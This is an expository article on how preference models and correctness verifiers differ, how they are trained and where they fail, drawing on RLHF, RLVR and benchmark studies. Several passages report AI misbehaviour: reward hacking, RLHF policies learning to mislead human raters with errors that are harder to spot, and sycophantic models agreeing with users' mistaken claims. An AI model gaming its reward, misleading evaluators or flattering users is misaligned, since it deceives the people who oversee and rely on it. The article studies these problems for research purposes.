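# Preference models and correctness verifiers: how to tell them apart, test them and use them

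## How preference models and verifiers are built

Developers of language models need to score answers automatically because a model can write far more of them than people can read. They mostly use two kinds of scorer. A preference model learns from people's choices between answers, and its score predicts which answer they would prefer. A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct by a stated standard, such as a reference answer, a test suite or a proof checker. The output of either can be used to rank answers or train another model. Researchers call any model used this way a reward model, whatever labels it learned from, so the term covers preference models and many verifiers.

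A school arithmetic problem can show the difference between a preference model and a verifier. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 such problems. In one of them, a kennel keeps three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3. The kennel needs 147 kilograms for a week, but one of the paper's language models counted only one dog of each breed and calculated 5 × 7 + 3 × 7 = 56. Suppose the wrong answer is explained in full sentences, with a line for each breed, while the right one reads only "21 × 7 = 147". A preference model might rate the wrong answer higher because it is better presented, while a verifier is meant to judge only whether the answer is correct.

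The preference model has to predict which of these two answers a person would pick, a task that doesn't require checking either one against the correct number, 147. A verifier with the answer key compares only the final numbers with 147, so it accepts one answer and rejects the other. Most people would notice the missing dogs, so the two scorers would probably agree on this problem. They disagree when a rater can't find the mistake in the time available, or doesn't look for it.

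### From people's choices to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built a preference model for summaries of Reddit posts, and the steps have changed little since. They collected several summaries of each post, some written by language models and some by the post's author. Hired raters picked the better of two summaries at a time, and the published data contain 64,832 of these comparisons. The team then took a language model that already wrote summaries and added a linear head, a small final layer that outputs a single number for the whole text. They trained the network until the summaries that raters had picked tended to get the higher numbers.

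The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a strength p greater than zero and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For each pair, the training loss is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score that the network outputs. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as "logistic regression on reward differences".

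The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the predicted choices. Stiennon and colleagues had to set a zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A preference score therefore has no built-in threshold that separates wrong answers from right ones. Given two wrong answers, the model still ranks one above the other. Scores on different questions also can't be compared unless something outside the loss puts them on a common scale.

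Now take a harder problem than the kennel, on which 55% of raters choose the polished wrong answer and 45% the plain right one. Let d be the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's. The average loss over these raters is

L(d) = −0.55 ln σ(d) − 0.45 ln σ(−d).

The slope of the loss is σ(d) − 0.55, which is zero when d = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The best-fitting model therefore scores the wrong answer about 0.20 higher than the right one, for a loss of 0.688. A model that scored the right answer higher by the same margin would have a loss of 0.708, so training that works as intended moves the model away from the correct order.

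If anything, more data of the same kind makes this worse. With 100 raters, there is about a 13% chance that a majority of the sample picks the right answer and the model learns the correct order by luck. With 10,000 raters, that chance is almost zero. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) derives how fast neural Bradley–Terry models converge and shows that the method is "order consistent", which means it aims at the true reward's ranking even if the scores are on a different scale. But in a model of human choices, the "true reward" is whatever drives those choices, and on this pair it favors the wrong answer.

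The calculation treats the pair in isolation, but a real network shares its parameters across all its training pairs. What it learns from easy problems, where raters did spot the error, could push the score the other way, although the loss for this pair does not encourage this. Changing the result reliably requires different labels, from raters who have more time, more expertise or an answer key, or who are less swayed by length and a confident tone.

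### Checking against a standard

The simplest verifier compares a model's final answer with a stored one. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses two methods typical of current practice. For one set of factual questions, it requires the strings to match exactly. For mathematics, it uses Math-Verify, a program that tests whether two expressions are equivalent, because string matching would reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". This kind of verifier also has to find the final answer in the model's output, so developers often require the model to put it in a fixed place, such as a box at the end.

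For code, the verifier runs the program on inputs whose correct outputs are known, and the program passes if it gets all of them right. A small function can also check whether a response follows an instruction such as "answer without the letter u". Each verifier checks only what it was written to test, so a program that passes every test may still fail on an input the tests don't include.

Proof checkers are the strictest verifiers. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to read the statement to find out whether it expresses the intended problem.

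All of these need an answer key, a test suite or a formal statement at the moment of checking, but learned verifiers do not. The word "verifier" entered this literature with these learned models. Cobbe and colleagues first trained a language model, the generator, on GSM8K. They had it write 100 solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 training problems and labeled each solution correct or incorrect by its final number alone. They then trained a second language model on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

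These labels were known to count a solution as correct even when it reached the right number through bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared labels for the final answer with labels for each step. Human annotators produced the step labels by marking the first major mistake in each solution. The model trained on final answers made predictions that agreed more closely with the step labels than with its own training labels. The researchers warned that this might be specific to GSM8K, but it illustrates that labels don't fully determine what a network learns. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected a much larger set of step labels, 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. Their model scores a solution by multiplying its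 estimated probabilities that each step is correct. The solution it ranked highest had the right final answer on 78.2% of the test problems.

An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, can be either a preference model or a verifier. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a well-known test of chatbots. The prompt gives the judge a question and two answers, and tells it to pick the better one by weighing "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Accuracy is only one of six considerations and there is no answer key, so the judge acts as a preference model. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses its judge as a verifier, giving it the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and having it reply YES or NO on correctness. A judge asked about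 correctness without a reference answer is also a verifier, but its standard is only as good as the judge model's own knowledge.

### The same machine with different labels

The 2020 preference model from Stiennon and colleagues and the 2021 learned verifier from Cobbe and colleagues are built in much the same way. Each is a language model with a small added part that outputs a number. The preference model makes one prediction per summary, while the verifier by default makes one after every token (a word or piece of a word). Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier that makes a single prediction per solution, and with suitable regularization it did about as well as the default version.

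The usual losses differ. A learned verifier is typically trained on single answers to predict a label of 1 or 0, while a preference model needs pairs. But the loss isn't a dependable way to tell them apart, because a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, label the correct one "chosen", and train with the same Bradley–Terry loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces much of the confusion over names to work that did this. On the hard problem above, the right answer would be labelled "chosen" every time, however many raters preferred the other. The loss would then keep falling as the right answer's lead grew, with no minimum at 0.20 or any other value. The network and the formula are unchanged, but the order of the two answers is reversed.

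The term "reward model" has been used for both preference models and verifiers. Stiennon and colleagues used it for a model of raters' choices, while Cobbe and colleagues called their model a verifier. A year later Uesato and colleagues described reward models as "also known as verifiers", and Lightman and colleagues used "reward model" for both lines of work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from a Chinese AI laboratory, uses the term more broadly still. Its "rule-based reward model" checks boxed answers and runs test cases. Its "model-based reward model" compares an answer with a reference where one exists. Where none does, as in creative writing, it scores the answer using only the question and the answer itself. The same trained model is therefore a verifier for questions with a reference answer and something close to a preference model for those without one.

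Recent models are also hard to classify by name or training loss. *HSRM* (2026) presents a "reward model" for solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and compares it with a "verifier" trained on a Bradley–Terry objective. A reader would take the first for a preference model because of its name, or the second because of its loss. The term "preference data" is ambiguous too, because the rankings in such data may come from people, ground-truth signals or another language model's judgments, as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, notes. Knowing what a scorer measures therefore requires finding out who or what decided the labels.

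*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) formally distinguishes reward models from verifiers. A reward model maps a question and an answer to any real number, a verifier maps them to 0 or 1, and the reward model is "only a proxy for the verifier". The two are related by a curve that gives the probability that an answer with a given score is correct. A user needs that curve to read a preference score as evidence of correctness. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't supply it, and for some kinds of question the curve may be flat or even slope downward.

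### Correctness, rating and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. R\* is true correctness. R^human is the rating that individual people give, usually under time pressure. R^train is the automatic score that replaces those ratings during training, because asking people every time would cost too much. On the 55% problem, the plain answer has the higher R\*, but people favor the polished answer by 55 to 45, and the polished answer's R^train is higher by 0.20.

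Their programming experiment compares a gold label, human ratings and a training score. The gold label, the best available record of whether an answer is right, counted a program as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, 34 on average. Human evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests; in a pilot they wrote about 2.4 simple ones. To imitate them, the researchers built a training score that accepted any program passing the two easiest tests. This score correlated with the human ratings at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's ratings correlated with another's (0.63), while the gold label correlated with them at only 0.49. So a program that runs unit tests, which would usually be called a verifier, matched the ratings of hurried evaluators more closely than the gold label did.

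Errors can enter this process at two points. Raters may approve wrong answers, and the reward model may predict the raters' judgments poorly. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the 2020 work, acknowledges the second problem. It describes the reward model as "only a proxy for human preferences", since the model learns from a small number of comparisons over a narrow range of summaries. Collecting more comparisons helps with this but does not correct the raters' own mistakes. Agreement rates are also easy to misread. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures measure agreement between people, so a mistake they all make would not lower them.

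Building a verifier doesn't require ratings, but someone still has to decide what counts as "correct". Gupta and Joshi illustrate this with a case that troubled Cobbe and colleagues, in which a solution reaches the right number through bad steps. If valid reasoning is part of the goal, that answer is incorrect even though the checker accepts it.

### What people do with the scores

The most direct use of a preference model or verifier is best-of-n. A language model writes n answers to a question, a scorer rates each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest rating. The language model doesn't change. Cobbe and colleagues used best-of-n with n = 100 and a learned verifier as the scorer. The procedure can also use a preference score, in which case it returns the answer people are predicted to like most. With a perfect verifier as the scorer, best-of-n would return a correct answer whenever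 at least one of the n was correct.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that it becomes more likely to write answers that a preference model scores highly. The policy writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm updates the policy using the score. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the policy's wording became less probable under the model it started from. Their reward was r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π is the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the preference model was trained on. This guards against over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Raters preferred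 the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps that loop but replaces the preference model with a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the term. The policy received a reward of 10 for an answer that passed the check and 0 otherwise, minus a similar penalty for drifting from the starting model. Of the roughly 30,000 training prompts, half were mathematics problems with known answers and half were instructions with requirements a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) popularized the approach by training a reasoning model on rule-based checks of mathematics, code and logic, with a second reward for putting the answer in the required format.

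DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because, they wrote, such models are "susceptible to reward hacking", meaning that the policy finds answers that score well without being good. They were referring to models trained on the correctness of outcomes and steps, so the warning applies to learned verifiers as well as preference models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, also distinguishes rewards computed by a fixed program from rewards estimated by a trained model. It describes the programs as hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal" and reserves trained models for judgments that no program can check, such as whether a reply was helpful.

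## What human preference says about correctness

A preference model learns from its raters' choices, so judging its score starts with asking who the raters were, what they could check and what question they answered. A pharmacist who checks two answers about a drug dose against a reference book gives much better evidence than a volunteer who skims them and picks one. But both choices appear in the training data in the same form, "A is better than B".

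Even the volunteers' clicks carry some information about correctness, and a large study of them makes the strongest case for trusting preference.

### Accuracy in 128,000 Arena votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people type a request, read answers from two randomly assigned language models and vote before they learn which models wrote them. They can pick either answer, declare a tie or reject both. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyzes 128,317 votes on English-language requests from 2024 and 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The study also recorded thirteen features of style, such as length, tables, emoji and tentative wording, to estimate how much voters value accuracy when the style is the same.

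Their model gives each answer a utility for each user:

utility = style + writer − w × L(s)

The style term adds up the user's tastes for the thirteen features, and the writer term covers whatever else people like about the language model that wrote the answer. L(s) is the cost of an accuracy score s below 10, and w, which averages 1, is the weight that the user puts on accuracy. Unless the user rejects both answers, the probability of choosing A over B is σ(utility of A − utility of B), the same function that turns a preference model's scores into predicted choices. For an average user and request, the estimates imply these choices between answers that differ in only one respect:

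| First answer against second | Lead in utility | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 10 against 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| Accuracy 10 against 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| Accuracy 10 against 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Accuracy 7 against 3 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Accuracy 10 against 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 60% |
| With a table against without | 0.16 | 54% |

Accuracy is the most valued attribute in the model, and the average user almost never picks an answer that scored 0 for it. But most of the penalty for inaccuracy falls at the bottom of the scale. An answer with a minor error or an unsupported claim could still score 6 or 7, and one scored 7 gets 43% of the votes against a perfect one. By these estimates, making the answer scored 7 three times as long, an increase of roughly one standard deviation, would more than make up the difference, and it would win about 52% of the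 time. Voters may like longer answers partly for their useful content, but that is separate from accuracy.

Users also differ widely in how much they weigh accuracy. In the model, 16% give it no weight, while the user at the 75th percentile weighs it 1.6 times as heavily as the average. Fradkin and colleagues also tried a version with three groups of users, which fitted the votes somewhat better. It put 35% of users near zero, 48% at about a fifth of the average weight and 17% at 5.3 times the average. The middle group would prefer a perfect answer to one scored 3 only about 56% of the time, so most of the information about accuracy would come from the smallest group. These may not be fixed types of people, since the analysis treats every vote as independent, and the same person might check one answer carefully and skim another.

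Approval can also rise with little change in accuracy. The researchers simulated users with tastes drawn from the preference model and told Gemini 2.5 Pro, in plain language, what each one liked. The tailored answers had a predicted win rate of 68% against Gemini's ordinary answers. Links, emoji, tables and length accounted for nearly all of the gain, and a link raises the preference model's score whether or not it works.

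Two features of the study limit what it can show about correctness. First, the accuracy scores come from a language model rather than an answer key. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put answers in the same band (0–3, 4–6 or 7–10) 81% of the time, but it agreed on only 46% of the answers the first judge had put in the middle band. Random mistakes by the judge would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is, while mistakes it shares with voters would make accuracy look more important, because a vote for a plausible falsehood that the judge scored as accurate would count as a vote for accuracy. Second, when a creative request left nothing to verify, the judge scored consistency and instruction-following instead.

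The model's other limit is that it can't represent people who prefer a less accurate answer, other things equal, because L(s) can only grow as the score falls and w can't be negative. When the researchers allowed negative weights, the model fitted about equally well and gave 10% of users a mild preference for less accurate answers. The votes aren't enough to distinguish these users from users who ignore accuracy.

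The raw votes don't depend on that restriction, but they still depend on the judge. When two answers had different accuracy scores, the higher-scored one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. When the scores fell in different bands, it won 64% of the time. A single Arena vote is therefore weak evidence of which answer is more accurate.

### How often raters agree

Developers who train preference models often hire and instruct raters, which should produce better labels than anonymous clicks. A common check is how often two raters pick the same answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the raters who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not passed the same screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

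Later studies found no higher agreement on which of two answers is better. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), agreement between pairs of raters on this question was 0.72, with half credit when only one of them declared a tie. Agreement on whether a single answer was acceptable was 0.84, though raters will often agree on that by chance if most answers are acceptable. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four judgments per pair from hired graduates who had passed a qualification test. Agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

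We can learn little about correctness from these agreement rates. Suppose that on every pair each rater independently picks the correct answer with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is about 73% when q = 0.84, but also when q = 0.16, where most raters pick the wrong answer. Low agreement does show that many of the labels reflect taste, guesswork or a close call.

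Preference labels also depend on the instructions raters are given. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other goals in labelling the training data. In the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A preference model trained on the earlier labels learns to put helpfulness first, however well the raters agree.

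### Errors behind a confident tone

Raters who care about accuracy can penalize an error only if they notice it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether crowdworkers notice errors. One group marked ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

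The researchers then gave the language models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The more errors the researchers found in a condition, the fewer the crowdworkers marked. In the cautious answers, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 7.1% and the researchers in 12.5%. With no instruction about tone, the figures were 4.3% and 20.3%. In the authoritative answers, they were 2.2% and 24.6%.

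The researchers knew what they were looking for and checked fewer answers than the crowd did, so their rates aren't a perfect gold label. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Neither comes close to explaining an elevenfold gap in the authoritative answers. The raters' working conditions may explain more. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid £0.60 per pair, and the median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. That suggests raters typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, in which they had to read a request and two answers, look up the facts and check for several other kinds of error.

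Arena data later provided a partial test of this. With judged accuracy held equal, Fradkin and colleagues found that assertive wording slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning, to about 49%, and tentative wording lowered it to about 48%. So the average voter doesn't particularly favor an assertive tone. But Hosking and colleagues raised a different problem, that an assertive tone makes errors harder to notice, and the Arena model has no term for that effect. The French government's arena, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting, though it offers no measurement of this.

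Hosking and colleagues also found that raters who had gone through the error checklist gave overall quality scores that tracked the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Asking about correctness first seems to change what people prefer.

### Answers that side with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken claim. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference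 model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Both effects were modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. The regression also couldn't distinguish justified agreement from flattery, because agreeing with a user who is right also counts as matching the user's beliefs.

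*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), has since made that distinction. It used a language model to judge whether each user's claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. For agreement that the judge considered inappropriate, the gaps were only 0.1 to 2.3 points. The researchers concluded that this weakens the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

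That conclusion is fair about flattery, but a small gap is not reassuring about correctness. In most pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so those pairs don't affect the gap. Only the pairs in which exactly one answer had the fault are useful, and the published percentages are enough to work out which answer people chose in them. The last column of the table gives the same result for the opposite fault, wrongly challenging a valid claim.

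| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred the answer that wrongly agreed | Preferred the answer that wrongly objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of user | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 50% | 39% |

If preference tracked correctness, both columns would be well below 50%. People did tend to reject answers that wrongly contradicted the user, most clearly in Arena. They rejected answers that wrongly agreed only about half the time, and somewhat less often in HH-RLHF. The judge probably made many mistakes, since the three language models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried as judges agreed with one another on only 71% to 78% of the inappropriate-agreement labels for Arena and HH-RLHF answers. Such mistakes would pull the figures in both columns toward 50%.

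The result also depends on who is choosing and why. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23.4 points in Arena but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Arena voters may simply pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values.

Experiments with live chatbots give similar results. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports a clear preference for unconditional validation.

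In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared accuracy with approval more directly. They gave one language model different standing instructions and tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. A version told to put accuracy before agreement finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, against 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Yet people who discussed policy questions with the accurate version rated it lower for respect, satisfaction and trust than others rated the unmodified model. They measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so the study doesn't show anyone choosing a wrong answer over a right one. People may also have disliked how the accurate version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself.

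### Choosing a falsehood over "I don't know"

In most of these studies, people could have missed the error. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, however, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two ChatGPT answers about a recent event and told them that ChatGPT admitted in one that it might not know and gave false information in the other. By the paper's main count, workers preferred the false answer in 69.6% of 355 choices. In a second version, workers had to judge whether a sentence in the answer they had chosen was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they were wrong. They still preferred the false answer in 68.25% of 400 choices.

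There is reason to treat these numbers more cautiously than people usually do. The paper's gender breakdown of the first experiment reverses the labels, showing 247 choices for the honest answer and 108 for the false one. The second experiment doesn't have this problem, but its result comes almost entirely from participants with a bachelor's degree, who chose the false answer 76% of the time. Everyone else chose it 8 times out of 54. Participants earned $0.50 for about three minutes' work and had no use for the answer, so they may have been judging which one looked more like a finished reply.

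A related experiment in the same paper shows that workers' preferences can depend on their task. When workers saw one answer with its true and false statements marked and the same answer without marks, 60% preferred the unmarked version. The share fell to 51% when they knew they would have to verify a sentence afterwards.

Later evidence on this preference is indirect. The small penalty for tentative wording in Arena suggests the same preference, but hedging isn't the same as admitting ignorance. What people say they want suggests the opposite. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied how 1,500 people in 75 countries would instruct an AI model to behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the responses, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by it, though, including claims with sources, expert opinion and unpopular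 views. The Mechanical Turk workers also said that accuracy mattered more to them than confidence. A choice between two answers doesn't record these stated wishes, so a preference model trained on such choices can learn to score an invented answer above an honest "I don't know".

### What the preference model inherits

Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They paired answers that corrected a user's misconception with convincingly written answers that confirmed it. The model tended to favor the truthful answer but sometimes preferred the sycophantic one, as did the human raters in the same study.

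They also found a simple improvement, which was to place each answer in a conversation where the user explicitly asks for the truth and have the same preference model score it there. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers then gave more truthful results than with the ordinary scores, so the model had evidently learned more about truth than those scores reflected.

A preference model can also add biases that its raters didn't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a test that developers could copy to find these added biases. A language model rewrites an answer to strengthen one feature, such as jargon, while keeping others, such as length, about the same. People then choose between the two versions, and the test counts how often the preference model disagrees with the majority. A disagreement points to a fault in the preference model, but the test can't detect biases that the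 model shares with people.

Correcting one bias at a time can create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and added a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, training had left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Wen and colleagues found that training can also make the raters' task harder, because a policy may learn to write errors that people miss more often.

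### Labelling conditions to check

Someone who can't test a preference score directly can still find out how its labels came about. If the instructions put helpfulness or personal liking first, the score is weak evidence of correctness from the start. Otherwise, four conditions matter most:

- Visibility of the error: Preference is good evidence when the fault is plain from the answer itself, such as an obvious fabrication or a missing step. It is poor evidence when the answer is mostly right, sounds authoritative or repeats the rater's own mistake.
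- Time: Raters need long enough to work through both answers. Two or three minutes may be enough to compare two poems, but not to check two long factual answers.
- Access to sources: An answer key, documentation or a way to run the code makes the label much stronger, provided that raters have to use it. Permission to search the web did little for the crowdworkers who checked authoritative answers.
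- Expertise: A rater who could have solved the problem alone gives better evidence than one who asked because they didn't know. The support for this is thinner, because the researchers who found so many more errors than the crowd had probably also worked more slowly.

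## How verifiers for mathematics, code and proofs go wrong

The main thing to find out about a verifier is what it checks, just as the main thing to find out about a preference score is how the raters made their choices. What a verifier checks is always narrower than whether the answer is right, so it goes wrong when a wrong answer passes the check or a right answer fails it.

Answer matchers, which compare a response with a stored answer, err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests and language models err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that which error is more common depends less on the type of verifier than on what it tests and who built it. The distinction matters most when a developer trains a policy on the verdicts, because the policy can learn to repeat a wrong answer that earns a reward.

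### Answer matchers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three matchers that developers often use in training. The one from the training library VERL mostly compares strings, while Qwen-Math and Math-Verify can also interpret mathematical notation. The researchers took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections, had several language models answer them and used GPT-4o to label whether each answer agreed with the reference. Two people relabelled 1,000 of the responses and agreed with GPT-4o on nearly all.

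On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that each of the three matchers accepted were correct (a precision of at least 0.99). Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted (1 minus the false negative rate), was lower. The table gives recall for answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest model in the study.

| Matcher | Average of four mathematics collections | Lowest of the four | General science |
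|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Some of the rejected answers were equivalent to the reference but written in another common form. For one problem, the reference was the binomial coefficient C(n, 4) and the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. For another, the reference was an angle of π/4 and the model wrote 45°. Answers to general science questions take more varied forms, and even the best matcher rejected 42% of the correct ones.

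Huang and colleagues also found lower recall for the stronger models, which they attribute to difficult problems that only those models can solve. But even if recall stayed the same, a larger share of the rejections would be mistakes as a model improved. Suppose a matcher rejects 7% of correct answers and 99% of wrong ones. About 7% of the rejected answers are correct if the model gets half its answers right, and about 39% are correct if it gets 90% right. Many of a strong model's recorded failures are therefore likely to be matcher errors. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

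A matcher's precision also depends on the accuracy of the model it grades. If 90% of the model's answers are correct and the matcher accepts 93% of those, it can have a precision of 0.99 and still accept about 8% of the wrong answers.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) looked for the causes of verifier errors without relying on labels. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so every rejection had to be an error. Four matcher configurations, each scored only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest scores, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from the same library, Math-Verify, under different settings. These two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs they both judged. With the default settings, 93.0% of the failures came from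 whitespace and punctuation, which are usually easy problems to fix.

These percentages shouldn't be used to rank matchers. About half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, a far higher share than real models produce. A simple string normalizer scored highest, but the simplest matcher did worst on the real answers that Huang and colleagues collected.

The configuration that scored 87.3% never rejected an equivalent answer. On the other 12.7% of rewrites it crashed, ran out of time or otherwise gave no verdict. It also systematically accepted some wrong answers, because it treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000. In Xin's tests it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference answer was smaller. A tolerance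 like this makes sense for a rounded measurement but not for a counting problem.

A missing verdict is easy to confuse with a rejection. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Math-Verify judged 83.6% of responses correctly when the answer was a number, but only 8.6% when it was free text. A verifier that rejected every response would have scored 50%, so mistaken rejections alone can't explain the 8.6%. Presumably Math-Verify returned no verdict on most of the free-text responses, and the benchmark counted that as an error. A developer who logs missing verdicts separately from rejections will notice this failure much sooner.

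Mistakes can also arise before the comparison or in the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the method for finding the final answer in a model's output can shift the model's score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Even a perfect matcher will reject a correct answer if the stored one is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems, and in about a fifth of the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.

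### Unit tests

HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, gives a model the name and description of a function and runs the code it writes against hidden tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates many more tests for the same tasks. With 80 times as many tests, HumanEval caught many wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. The largest drops in models' pass rates ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts counted per task.

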